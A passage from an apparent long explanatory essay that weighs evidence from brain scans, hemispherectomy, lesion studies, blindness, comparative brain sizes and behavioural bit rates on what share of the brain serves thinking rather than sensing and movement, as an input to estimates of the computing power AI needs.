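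Activity during tasks supports the same conclusion. Assem and colleagues found that, outside the cortex, hard tasks raised activity most clearly in the cerebellum and in the caudate, a structure deep in each hemisphere. The hard and easy versions involved similar button presses, so hand movements are unlikely to explain the difference.

Neither result shows how much the cerebellum contributes to thinking. A cerebellar region's activity can follow the cortex's because it receives signals from there, even if the cortex could work without the signals it sends back. The scans support the view that the cerebellum is involved in more than movement better than they support any particular estimate of its role in thinking. Studies of people with cerebellar damage can test that role more directly.

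The cerebellum's function makes a substantial difference to estimates based on surface area rather than synapses. The core is 51% of the cortex by Van Essen's estimate, and the cerebellar sheet is 80% as large as the cortical sheet. If all of the cerebellum serves movement, the core is 28% of the combined surface. If the cerebellum divides between the two kinds of work as the cortex does, which is roughly what Buckner's result suggests, the core stays at 51%.

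### Whether there is a clean border

All these shares assume that a piece of tissue either serves input and output or does not. Antikythera's *Ourselves*, a book chapter on the brain and the self, rejects that division altogether. It criticises the picture of sensory and motor areas as computer peripherals attached to a central processor in association cortex. Sensory, motor and association areas have similar wiring, full of feedback connections, and the chapter argues that they all do the same job of predicting what will happen next.

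Areas with similar wiring can still do different jobs, because they can run the same kind of circuit on different inputs. A machine that receives text doesn't need to predict input from a retina. If the cortex is this uniform, surface area is a better guide to computation, which helps the estimators in one respect.

The connections between areas don't show an obvious border either. Van Essen and Glasser describe a mouse study that used tracers, substances that spread along nerve fibres, to find out which areas send signals to which. Of the possible pathways among the areas examined, 97% existed. But the connections varied in strength by several orders of magnitude, and they allow that some of the weakest may be accidents of development with little function. A diagram of only the strong connections might show gaps between sensing and thinking that a diagram of every connection would not.

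Researchers have tested the border in mice by recording where particular signals appear. For *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, published in 2025, the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between many research groups, trained mice to turn a small wheel to show on which side of a screen a striped pattern had appeared. Sometimes the pattern was faint, and for stretches of trials it appeared more often on one side, so a mouse did best by combining what it saw with what it had learned to expect. During the task, fine electrode probes recorded individual neurons throughout the brain, including the cortex, cerebellum and brainstem. Signals about the pattern were relatively confined and appeared early in the visual areas. Signals related to the coming movement and to the reward for a correct answer were present almost everywhere.

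Two studies from 2019 had already found movement signals in unexpected parts of the brain. In *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded large populations of neurons in the visual cortex of mice that had no task to do. Much of the activity that could have been mistaken for noise tracked the animals' running, whisking and other facial movements, and related signals appeared across the forebrain. In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, Simon Musall and colleagues imaged activity over much of the upper surface of the cortex while mice performed a trained decision task. Movements that the task didn't require, such as fidgeting, accounted for more of the variation in activity between trials than the stimuli or the decisions did.

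A region can receive a signal without being devoted to it, so it doesn't follow that nearly the whole mouse brain is motor, or that the distinction is meaningless. For example, the image on the retina jumps every time the eyes move, yet the world seems to stay still. *Ourselves* explains that regions that control the eye muscles send other parts of the brain a signal about the movement, called an efference copy, which lets the visual system compensate for it. Pressing gently on one eyelid moves the eye without producing this signal, so the world appears to shift. A visual area that receives movement signals may therefore be using them for vision.

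Running and fidgeting also go with alertness, which can change activity across the brain without carrying any detail about the movement. With enough neurons, an analyst can detect a signal that makes up only a small part of a region's activity. Musall's study avoids this problem by measuring how much of the variation the movements account for. But a region could do the same demanding calculation on every trial and show little variation from it, so variation between trials doesn't measure computation. To find out whether a task depends on a region, researchers have to switch the region off or study animals and people who have lost it.

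### From mice to people

The mouse results are also an uncertain guide to human brains, because the mouse's cortex is much smaller and divided differently. *Parcellating Cerebral Cortex* gives its area as 0.84 square centimetres per hemisphere, about a thousandth of a person's. *Establishing neuroanatomical correspondences across mouse and marmoset brain structures* reports that areas for movement and the body senses take up 47% of cortical volume in the mouse and 12% in the marmoset, a small monkey. Association areas in the parietal and temporal lobes take up 4.5% in the mouse and 21% in the marmoset.

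Neuron counts give a similar picture of the mouse. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* reports that the areas for the body senses hold about a quarter of all cortical neurons, and that more than half of those are in the part that represents the face. Mice explore with their whiskers, so a study that finds whisker and face movements reflected across the mouse cortex is examining something that occupies a large share of it. The mouse also has very little association cortex, which is the part in dispute in humans.

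There is direct evidence that movement signals are weaker in at least some primate visual areas than in the mouse. Talluri and colleagues (2023) recorded from the visual cortex of macaques and found that spontaneous movements drove its activity only minimally. The mouse recordings show that a mammal's brain can distribute information about movement very widely, but they can't show what fraction of human association cortex serves sensing and movement, which is the number a hardware estimate would need.

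Some mixing of the senses clearly happens in people too, even in early cortical areas. Sereno and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers watched a hand while someone touched one of its fingers. The sight activated the matching part of the finger map in the volunteers' own primary touch cortex, although nothing had touched them.

Such mixing would barely change the core's share if it is near half, but could greatly increase a very small share. Suppose every area uses a fifth of its computation for the other kind of work. Starting from Van Essen's human figures, the core would lose a fifth of its 51% and gain a fifth of the other 49%, ending up at 50.6%. But if the areas labelled as core made up only 1% of the cortex, the same mixing would raise the core's true share to about 21%. Even if sensory and motor areas used just 2% of their computation for thinking, the true share would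 be about 3%. A claim that the core is only a few per cent of the brain therefore needs evidence that sensory and motor tissue does almost no thinking, and the existing maps and recordings don't provide it.

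## People with missing or reassigned brain tissue

If a small core of the brain does the thinking, people who lose tissue outside it should think about as well as before. And when sensory tissue receives no signals from its sense organ, some of it might support thinking instead and make the person better at it. Surgery, birth defects, strokes and blindness all provide evidence about these predictions, though none is a clean experiment.

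### Living with one hemisphere

In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove one of the brain's two hemispheres or cut its connections to the rest of the brain. Most patients are children with severe epilepsy that starts on one side and that drugs cannot control. Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues (2004), in *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children*, followed up 71 of the 79 children who had the operation at Johns Hopkins Hospital between 1968 and 1997. In all but two of the 79, the surgeons took out the cortex of one side and left most of the deeper structures. Fifty-three of the children took intelligence tests both before the operation and some years after it. (Test makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.)

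| Cause of the seizures | Children | Mean IQ before | Mean IQ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's encephalitis, an inflammation that destroys one hemisphere | 31 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| Cortical dysplasia, a malformation that arises before birth | 15 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| Strokes and blood-vessel disorders | 7 | 72.7 | 78.7 |

The mean IQ of all 53 children was about 68 before surgery and 66 after. IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 children, fell by 15 or more in 11 and rose by 15 or more in eight.

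The removed half of the cortex was diseased, so the two-point difference in IQ may understate what a healthy half contributes. Cleveland Clinic's *Seizure freedom is the best single predictor of functional outcome*, which draws on a series of 170 children, reports that almost all patients already have weakness on one side and no useful function in that hand before surgery. Seizures can also disturb the healthy hemisphere, so an operation that stops them may raise scores even though it removes tissue that a healthy child would have used. Scores can also rise after smaller operations. *IQ changes after pediatric epilepsy surgery*, a review of many studies, found that IQ rose in 207 of the 327 children with individual results and fell in 107. *Cognitive performance in distinct groups of children undergoing epilepsy surgery*, a study of 203 children, found larger gains in those who started with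 low scores, which it attributes to early surgery stopping the seizures before they could do more harm to development.

A healthy brain would be a better baseline. The children with Rasmussen's encephalitis had their first seizures at about six, on average, and many had presumably developed normally until then. Their mean IQ after surgery was 76, which is 24 points below the population average. Some of that loss must come from the disease, so 24 points is probably a high estimate of the effect of losing a hemisphere in childhood. The children with cortical dysplasia lost about as much tissue but scored far lower, both before and after surgery. Pulsifer and colleagues suggest that their remaining hemisphere may have been abnormal too. The condition of the remaining tissue seems to have mattered much more than the amount removed.

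Results in later series are broadly similar. *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen's encephalitis*, a review, cites a 2024 study of 44 patients in which 64% had stable cognition after the operation. Individual outcomes vary widely. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* describes 23 patients, of whom two finished university and hold driving licences, and six have cognitive impairments too severe for them to take part in ordinary social life.

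Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, studied six people from the top of this range. They had lost a hemisphere between the ages of three months and eleven years and were in their twenties or early thirties when studied. They scored between 91 and 118 on verbal comprehension, with a mean of 105.5, slightly above the population average. On perceptual organisation, which includes tasks such as completing visual patterns, they scored between 72 and 95, with a mean of 85. All six did better on the verbal measure, including the two who had lost the left hemisphere, which handles most language in most adults. Of the two abilities, verbal ability is the more important for desk work done through text. However, hemispherectomy removes half the field of view, which may have lowered the perceptual scores.

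The researchers also scanned the six people at rest. They divided the remaining hemisphere into 200 patches, assigned each patch to one of seven networks known from healthy people, and measured how closely activity in different patches rose and fell together. Links within networks were about as strong as in a comparison group of 1,482 healthy people, but links between networks were unusually strong, above the 95th percentile in four of the six people.

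The test scores of Kliemann's six patients are much better evidence of thinking than their scans, because resting networks also persist in hemispheres that surgeons have disconnected and left in the skull. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* found them in the isolated right hemispheres of two patients, even though blood flow there was well below normal. *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere*, a conference abstract, reports a similar result. An isolated hemisphere cannot speak or press a button, so nobody can find out whether it is solving problems.

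Hemispherectomy is weak evidence about the size of the core because each hemisphere has its own visual, motor and association cortex. The operation therefore removes about half of the core along with half of everything else, whether the core is 1% of the brain or 60%. The best outcomes suggest that half a core can be enough for normal verbal ability. That might justify halving a hardware estimate, but not dividing it by a hundred. Even halving it assumes that the tests would detect any ability lost with the missing half.

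Most of these patients also lost their hemisphere young, when surviving tissue can take over work it would not normally do. Pulsifer and colleagues cite studies suggesting that adults who lose the left hemisphere suffer more damage to their language. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a partial exception, a middle-aged man who was doing well six years after a massive stroke destroyed nearly all of one hemisphere. His case shows that such a recovery is possible, but not how often it happens or how much his brain had to reorganise first.

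### Growing up without a cerebellum

The cerebellum should be a more selective test, because it holds four fifths of the brain's neurons and, on the older view, serves only movement. Some people do grow up without one, but every well-studied case had trouble with movement, such as late walking or slurred speech. They also had trouble with thinking. They learned to talk late, did poorly at school, or had low intelligence according to their doctors. *Small but Mighty*, a review of misconceptions about the cerebellum, uses the word "neuromyth" for the popular story that some people grow up without one and live normally.

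Evidence from people without a cerebellum is limited. *Consensus Paper*, a joint review of how the cerebellum develops, describes its absence as extremely rare. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* reports that many of those affected die early, so data on how the survivors behave are few and inconsistent. It also notes that they usually have some remnants of cerebellar tissue. People whose cerebellum is present but underdeveloped are easier to find, and almost all of them have both cognitive and motor impairments.

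It isn't clear how much of this is due to the missing cerebellum. *Terminology in morphological anomalies of the cerebellum does matter* lists gene mutations, bleeding around birth and the after-effects of prematurity among the causes of its absence, and any of these could also harm the rest of the brain. The patient in the *Cerebellar Agenesis* study, for example, also had abnormally folded cortex on both sides. A child who walks late and speaks unclearly also gets less practice at exploring and talking, which may hold back learning even if the tissue for thinking is intact.

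With those reservations, the cases count against assigning the whole cerebellum to movement, and they fit the scans that link most of it to association cortex. They also give another reason not to measure computing power by counting neurons. By that measure, someone with no cerebellum would have a fifth of a normal brain's computing power, yet some people without one walk, talk and go to school.

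*Small but Mighty* also notes that children whose cerebellum is injured early, by tumour treatment or preterm birth, often have lasting cognitive problems. The cerebellum may therefore matter more for learning to think than for thinking. If so, its counterpart in a machine would add more to the computing power needed for training than to that needed to run the finished system, but there are too few cases to establish this.

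### Damage to particular regions

Studying adults with a localised brain injury avoids some of these difficulties, since most of them had grown up with normal brains before the injury. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 such adults to test whether injury to the multiple-demand network, which lies in the frontal and parietal lobes, lowers fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

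The researchers estimated how much of the multiple-demand network and the language network each patient had lost. They scanned healthy volunteers, 63 of them doing a spatial memory task and 220 reading sentences or lists of made-up words. From the scans, they mapped how likely each point in the brain was to belong to each network, then laid each patient's injury over both maps. They measured fluid intelligence with puzzles made of shapes or letters, and used age and a word-reading test to estimate how well each patient would have done before the injury.

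Patients who had lost more of the multiple-demand network tended to have larger drops in fluid intelligence, with a correlation of 0.30. Damage to the language network was unrelated to these drops, but it did predict poor verbal fluency, which damage to the multiple-demand network did not. The verbal fluency test gives people a minute to list words that begin with a given letter.

Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, had already found in the same patients that damage elsewhere in the cortex did not predict a loss of fluid intelligence. The size of injuries at the back and underside of the brain, where much of the cortex is visual, made no difference, as the first prediction requires. But the researchers had excluded anyone with a blind area in the visual field, and so presumably most people with damage to primary visual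 cortex. They had also excluded anyone with obvious aphasia (loss of language), which may have hidden some of the effect of damage to the language network.

A correlation of 0.30 means that damage to the network accounted for about 9% of the variation in how much patients had lost. That share is small, probably in part because each injury destroyed only a small piece of a network that spans both hemispheres. No study of this kind has tested what is left when the whole proposed core is gone.

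Other lesion studies also find that damage to particular regions lowers intelligence, but they disagree about which regions. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) examined 241 patients and linked general intelligence to frontal and parietal regions and the white matter that connects them. Bowren, Adolphs and colleagues made a similar map in *Multivariate lesion-behavior mapping of general cognitive ability and its psychometric constituents* (2020) and used it to predict the scores of a new group of stroke patients, with a correlation of 0.42. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* notes that the 2010 study pointed to the front tip of the left frontal lobe, while Bowren and colleagues pointed to white matter deep in the left hemisphere. Its own results point mainly to the right frontal lobe, as Neuroscience News' *Brain Area Necessary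 for Fluid Intelligence Identified* reports.

The choice of test explains some of this. Many intelligence tests measure acquired knowledge as well as reasoning. According to *Binet's Error*, John Duncan uses this to explain why people with frontal damage often keep a normal IQ. But it may not explain everything, since *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* cites a study by Tranel and colleagues that found no link between frontal damage and scores on a test of reasoning with patterns.

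White matter's role is another reason lesion studies can't measure the size of the core, though they can help find it. An injury to white matter can disconnect undamaged regions, so damage can ruin reasoning even in a place that does little of the computing.

Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, used evidence from brain lesions to test theories of why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. If every ability depended on one patch of cortex, damage to that patch should lower all of them. They conclude that an injury confined to one part of the cortex instead causes local losses, so it can lower one ability without lowering others that normally correlate with it.

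This is consistent with the finding by Woolgar and colleagues that patients could lose fluid intelligence or verbal fluency separately. The two would conflict only if the multiple-demand network were a bottleneck for every ability, and the fluency result cannot show whether it is. Patients with higher fluid intelligence also produced more words (the correlation was 0.41), and the researchers removed this shared variation before testing how damage affected fluency. Damage to the network could have reduced fluency by lowering fluid intelligence, and their analysis would not have shown it.

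On either reading, researchers have found no single small region whose loss stops all thinking, which fits the brain scans that showed separate networks for language and for hard problems. Sensory regions may also contribute to thinking. Di Plinio, Perrucci and colleagues (2025) report in *Intrinsic brain mapping of cognitive abilities* that people whose sensory and motor areas formed more efficient networks tended to have higher fluid intelligence. This is only a correlation, and efficient sensory networks might just be one sign of a brain in good general condition.

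### Blindness

People blind from birth provide the most direct test of the second prediction. Visual areas cover 27% of the human cortex on Van Essen's map, but in these people they have no images to process. Marina Bedny and colleagues showed in *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults* (2011) that parts of the visual cortex respond to language instead. Sentences produced more activity than lists of unconnected words or nonsense did, much as they do in the usual language areas. In later experiments by Shipra Kanjlia, Bedny and others, parts of blind people's visual cortex became more active as sums got harder.

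A region can respond to language without helping to understand it, so Amir Amedi and colleagues tested whether blind people use visual cortex for language by briefly disrupting it with magnetic pulses. Pulses aimed at the back of the head caused blind volunteers, but not sighted ones, to make more mistakes when thinking of a verb to go with a noun. This suggests that visual cortex helps process language in blind people. The result favours estimators who treat the cortex as fairly uniform, since the same tissue can apparently serve either sight or thought depending on the input it receives.

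There is no good evidence that blind people, with this extra tissue, have higher general intelligence than sighted people, although they tend to do better on some tests of hearing and of memory for words and digits. A modest rise would be hard to detect. Many reasoning tests use pictures, so researchers have to rely on spoken or tactile versions, and some causes of blindness, such as extreme prematurity, also harm the rest of the brain.

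A large rise should still be visible, and a very small core seems to imply one. If the core is 1% of the cortex and a twentieth of the visual cortex joins it, the core more than doubles. If the core is 51%, the same change enlarges it by less than 3%, which would probably go unnoticed. Anyone who thinks the core is tiny therefore has to explain why doubling it has so little effect. Perhaps the reassigned tissue is poor at reasoning, or perhaps the amount of tissue doesn't limit reasoning.

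The usual defence is that a brain adapting to blindness within one lifetime differs from one that evolved without sight. Genes lay down much of the visual cortex's wiring before birth, and tissue with connections suited to images may never become very good at logic. Blind people also have to navigate the world with less information, so some of the freed tissue may go to hearing, touch and remembering where things are. Practice at these tasks could explain why their memory is better without any gain in reasoning. Similarly, attempts to raise fluid intelligence by training working memory improved people's performance on memory tasks, but the gains mostly failed to carry over.

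Evolution could have wired the same tissue for thought from the start. But it might equally have sharpened the other senses or shrunk the brain to save energy, so even a real sightless species would not be a clean test. The designer of a machine has more freedom than either evolution or a blind person's brain, because the designer does not have to build visual circuits first and then find another use for them. So ordinary intelligence in blind people does not rule out a small core, though it does leave the idea without what would have been its most direct support.

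## Comparing species: do larger bodies need larger brains for their senses?

We can also estimate how much of the brain serves input and output by comparing species. Brain sizes can evolve over millions of years, while a blind person's brain has only one lifetime to find new uses for its visual tissue. An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, and a sperm whale's can reach 9.2 kg, according to the review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Neither animal seems smarter than a person. If the extra tissue handles the senses, perhaps much of the human brain does too.

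*Are big brains for processing sensory input?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues mostly by elimination that larger animals need larger brains to process sensory input. It starts from the claim that mammals with the same brain size relative to their body size tend to be about equally intelligent. A bigger animal therefore needs a bigger brain to be as intelligent as a smaller one, and something other than intelligence must be using the extra tissue. Powering larger muscles can't explain it, because nerves only send muscles a signal, and a stronger contraction takes more frequent impulses rather than larger ones. Resistance to injury is unlikely, since a thicker skull would use less energy than spare brain tissue. Fine control of movement can't explain the blue whale's large brain, because the whale hardly has limbs. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so the extra tissue must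 be doing something useful.

The remaining explanation is the senses. Programs that process images need a lot of computing, and a large animal can both collect more sensory data and supply energy to the tissue that interprets it. The writer concludes that human intelligence is far below the biological limit, because a brain might be able to give up some sensory resolution for more general thinking.

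The default guess in AI forecasts is that human-level intelligence takes about as much processing power as a brain has. One commenter pointed out that if the post is right, it should take a lot less, particularly for AI that works with text.

### The encephalization quotient

The post's first premise depends on a way of comparing brains across body sizes. Dividing brain mass by body mass doesn't work well, because it favours small animals. *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* gives the example of a shrew, whose brain is 10% of its body mass, against less than 2% for a man. The psychologist Harry Jerison instead compared each brain with the one he would expect in a typical mammal of the same body mass. The result is the encephalization quotient (EQ):

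EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)), with both masses in grams

With this exponent, the formula predicts that an animal eight times as heavy as another will have a brain four times as heavy. For a 65 kg person it predicts 194 g, so an actual brain of 1,508 g gives an EQ of 7.8. For a five-tonne elephant it predicts 3,509 g, and the 4,619 g brain that Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissected gives an EQ of 1.3. Published values vary with the baseline. *Aging*, a paper on what elephants can teach researchers about growing old, gives the elephant an EQ of about 2.0. Some biologists prefer an exponent of 3/4, which would raise the human EQ from about six times the elephant's to more than eight times.

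The usual rationale for EQ is that a body of a given size needs a given amount of brain to run it, and the rest is free for thinking. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* describes this reasoning and contrasts people with elephants and whales, whose brains devote more tissue to the body. Taken literally, this reasoning makes the body's share of the brain 1 ÷ EQ, which is 76% for an elephant and 13% for a person. So the commenter's conclusion doesn't follow even if the post is right about elephants, because the same reasoning would leave 87% of the human brain for thinking. But the 13% is unreliable, because a typical mammal uses some of its brain to think, and a person may have better eyes and hands than a typical mammal of the same mass.

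It is also doubtful that animals with the same EQ are equally intelligent. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues point out that the African elephant, with an EQ of 1.3, ranks level with walruses, camels and squirrels, although elephants cooperate on tasks and can recognise themselves in mirrors. Capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than great apes but behave less flexibly. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* cites Deaner and colleagues' finding that across non-human primates, overall brain size predicts cognitive ability better than EQ does. This is a serious problem for the post, because if primates with bigger brains tend to be cleverer whatever their body size, at least some of the extra tissue in large primates probably helps them think.

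The formula also predicts too large a brain for very large animals. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, fitted brain mass against body mass for 1,504 mammals and found that the relationship is curved even on logarithmic scales, with brain mass rising more slowly among large species. The same researchers found a similar curve across 4,679 species, from insects to whales, in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (2025). A straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kg for a sperm whale, while the curve predicts about 7 kg. They put its actual brain mass at 7.8 kg, which is a third below the first prediction and slightly above the second. They also discarded a figure for the blue whale's brain that several datasets repeat, because it came from a dehydrated specimen.

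The bend also counts against the simplest version of the sensory explanation, in which brains grow in proportion to the area of skin they have to monitor. A body's surface grows roughly as the 2/3 power of its mass, so the line would then be straight.

### What fills an elephant's brain

The post's main example was the elephant's exceptional sense of smell, which it linked to the animal's giant cerebellum. The piriform cortex, which processes smells, is in the cerebrum. The writer had placed it in the cerebellum after misreading "cerebrum", and conceded the mistake when a commenter pointed it out. In the elephant that Herculano-Houzel and colleagues examined, the olfactory bulb, where smell signals enter the brain, weighed 42 g, or less than 1% of the brain. Smell also uses tissue further in, but the bulb's weight doesn't suggest that smell takes up much of the extra 3 kg.

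The cerebellum holds 251 billion of the elephant's 257 billion neurons. (The researchers counted half of one adult male's brain and doubled the result.) It has 45 neurons for every one in the cortex, compared with about four in the other mammals they had counted. They speculate that the trunk explains the extra neurons, because it has a very sensitive tip and no bones or joints to limit how it bends. They also considered the elephant's very low-pitched calls but thought them a less likely cause. Some bats that navigate by echoes also have a relatively large cerebellum, but in their case the cortex is unusually small.

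If the trunk is the reason, the post is partly right, because most of the elephant's extra neurons would serve input and output, though for touch and movement rather than smell. But the cerebellum makes up only a quarter of the brain's mass, and the remaining 3.4 kg is more than twice the mass of a whole human brain. The cerebellum's neurons also have so few synapses each that they probably do much less computing than you would expect from their number.

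Most of the remaining mass is cortex. The elephant's cortex weighs 2.8 kg, including the white matter, more than twice as much as a person's, but it has only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number. Elephants therefore have no surplus of cortical neurons to explain. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that people owe their superior abilities to their larger number of cortical neurons. Their earlier hypothesis also counted the cerebellum's neurons, and they narrowed it when the elephant data contradicted it, so those data can't independently test the new version.

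### Visual cortex in primates

Primates allow a more direct test because researchers have measured the primary visual cortex (V1), a sensory area, in many species. *Cortical adaptation of the night monkey to a nocturnal niche environment* gives the size of V1 in three monkeys, and Van Essen's atlas gives the human figures.

| Species | Cortex, one hemisphere | V1, one hemisphere | V1's share |
|---|---|---|---|
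| Marmoset | 11 cm² | 2.2 cm² | 20% |
| Night monkey | 20 cm² | 3.8 cm² | 19% |
| Macaque | 99 cm² | 12 cm² | 12% |
| Human | 950 cm² | 21 cm² | 2% |

The human cortex is about ninety times as large as the marmoset's, but human V1 is only about ten times as large. If primates had evolved large brains mainly to take in more visual data, V1 should have grown in proportion to the cortex.

V1 does grow with body size, though. *What can volumes reveal about human brain evolution?* (de Sousa and Proulx, 2014) gives its volume as 0.14 cubic centimetres in a 54 g mouse lemur and 15.24 in a person. Its number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to its volume. Species with a larger V1 also see finer detail, and bigger bodies generally have bigger eyes, so larger primates probably do collect more visual data, as the post supposes. Across 12 species, V1's volume accounted for 77% of the variation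 in sharpness of vision, but only 38% after correcting for similarities between related species, so the link with eyesight is less certain than it first appears.

Humans are the clearest exception to the idea that bigger brains have more tissue for the senses. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, but its V1 is similar in size or somewhat larger. De Sousa and Proulx report that, relative to the whole brain, V1 has shrunk more in modern humans than any other cortical area.

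V1 is only the first stage of vision, however, and later stages have grown more. V1 is less than twice as large in people as in macaques, while visual cortex as a whole is five times as large on Van Essen's maps. Vision does take up a smaller share of the brain in people than in macaques, but the V1 figures exaggerate the difference.

### Other reasons for a big brain

Some of the extra mass may do no extra computing, because large brains often have larger cells and longer connections. A milligram of an elephant's cortical grey matter contains about a sixth as many neurons as a milligram of a person's. Larger neurons may have more synapses, so each may do more computing, but mass is still a poor measure of how much computing a brain does.

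The relationship between brain mass and number of neurons also depends on the kind of animal. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* reports that a rodent's cortex needs about 45 times the volume to hold ten times as many neurons, while a primate's needs only about nine times. *Evolution of the human brain* reports that in monkeys, apes and people, white matter still grows faster than the brain as a whole. Venditti and colleagues found that the efficiency of the brain's connections didn't explain the bend in their curve, but they didn't test whether it explains why bigger animals have bigger brains.

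A second possibility is that a larger body takes more brain to run. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior* calls this the somatic factor hypothesis. *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* gives temperature regulation and cell metabolism as examples of the work involved. The elephant provides some evidence against this. Its body is some seventy times heavier than a person's, and the parts of its brain outside the cortex and cerebellum, which include the brainstem, weigh nearly five times as much. Yet those parts have about 0.7 billion neurons, the same as in a person.

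Control of movement is harder to rule out. One commenter on LessWrong suggested that the cerebellum learns to predict the slower cortex's commands and send them early. If signals take longer to cross a large brain, an elephant would need especially good predictions to avoid tripping. The commenter called this a pet theory and didn't know whether elephant brains are slow.

Big animals may also face harder problems. Another commenter noted that blue whales search a huge three-dimensional space for food that keeps moving, and predicted that the regions for learning and remembering places would take up much of their brain. If so, the extra tissue would belong to the core rather than to input/output. Primate researchers have similar theories, in which either finding food or keeping track of companions drove the growth of intelligence. A participant who favoured the "big brains are for big problems"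 idea admitted that it is hard to test, because nobody knows how much computation it takes to survive in a given environment.

Finally, evolution may put less pressure on a large animal to keep its brain compact. A few extra grams of brain burden a flying bird more than an extra kilogram burdens a whale. Birds do pack their neurons tightly. *Bird brains* cites a count by Olkowicz and colleagues, who found about twice as many neurons in songbird and parrot brains as in primate brains of similar size. A larger share of those neurons is in the forebrain than in mammals. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium, the bird's counterpart of the cortex, for every neuron in the cerebellum, compared with 0.26 in mammals.

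These small brains can support both thinking and excellent senses. Ravens did about as well as great apes on the tests in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, and falcons are known for their sharp eyesight. So the demands of the senses alone can't explain why a whale has a brain that weighs kilograms. Weak pressure for efficiency could explain it, and in that case we could infer very little from the brain's size about how much computing it does.

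### From a trend across species to a share of one brain

*Whatever you want*, a study of inconsistency in research on primate brain evolution, notes that body size accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size between primates. This percentage describes how closely brain size tracks body size across species, not how much of a primate's brain runs the body and its senses. In two hypothetical groups of mammals, an animal eight times as heavy as another always has a brain four times as heavy. Brains in one group devote 90% of their tissue to input and output, and brains in the other devote 10%. A graph of brain mass against body mass would look the same for both groups.

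From body size, the EQ formula predicts only 194 g of the human brain. Even if all of that served input and output, we still wouldn't know what the other 1,314 g does. It might all be for thinking, or people might use most of it for sharper vision, speech and skilled hands. The input/output share could then be anywhere from 13% to nearly 100%, a range that includes the 49% that Van Essen's map gives for the cortex.

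## Information rates: a billion bits in, ten bits out

The brain can also be divided by how quickly information moves through it, rather than by tissue. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a 2024 preprint later published in *Neuron*, Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer brain", which handles signals from the senses and to the muscles, from an "inner brain", which combines a small selection of those signals with goals and memories to decide what to do. They estimate that the senses take in about 10^9 bits per second and that the inner brain steers behaviour at about 10 bits per second.

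A rate in bits per second measures how much information passes through a system, which can be very different from how much computing the system does. A ratio of a hundred million to one therefore doesn't prove that thinking needs only a small part of the brain.

### Counting behaviour in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of N equally likely options conveys log2 N bits, so picking one of eight conveys three. If some options are likelier than others, the average is lower. The general formula is Claude Shannon's entropy, where p_i is the probability of option i:

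H = −Σ p_i log2 p_i

The measured information rate of behaviour depends on how finely an observer distinguishes actions. Someone who records finger movements to the nearest micron will count more bits than someone who records them to the nearest centimetre. Zheng and Meister avoid this problem by specifying a task and counting only the differences that matter to it. When a typist copies a manuscript, for example, they count which key is hit and ignore millisecond differences in timing. They also subtract any variation that remains once the observer knows the task and its context, because that variation is noise, and it is zero for a typist who makes no mistakes.

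An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each keystroke would convey log2 27, or almost 5 bits. But English is so predictable that a character conveys only about 1 bit to someone who has read the text before it. At five characters a word, the rate is:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters.

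Zheng and Meister collected similar estimates for many other tasks:

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a flashing light | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the forearm rapidly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
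| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects at a glance | 30–50 |

The highest of these is ten times the lowest, so "10 bits per second" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Some of the individual figures are also doubtful. For the video game Tetris, they report about 7 bits per second, but their inputs (36 possible placements for a piece, and three or four pieces a second) seem to give 16 to 21. These uncertainties are small compared with the factor of a hundred million between input and output.

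The Rubik's cube example is a response to the objection that typists think faster than their fingers can move. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it from memory. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or about 2^65, so he took in about 65 bits while hardly moving. That is about 12 bits per second, close to the typist's rate. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister argues from results like this that neither the fingers nor the voice is the bottleneck.

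### The billion bits

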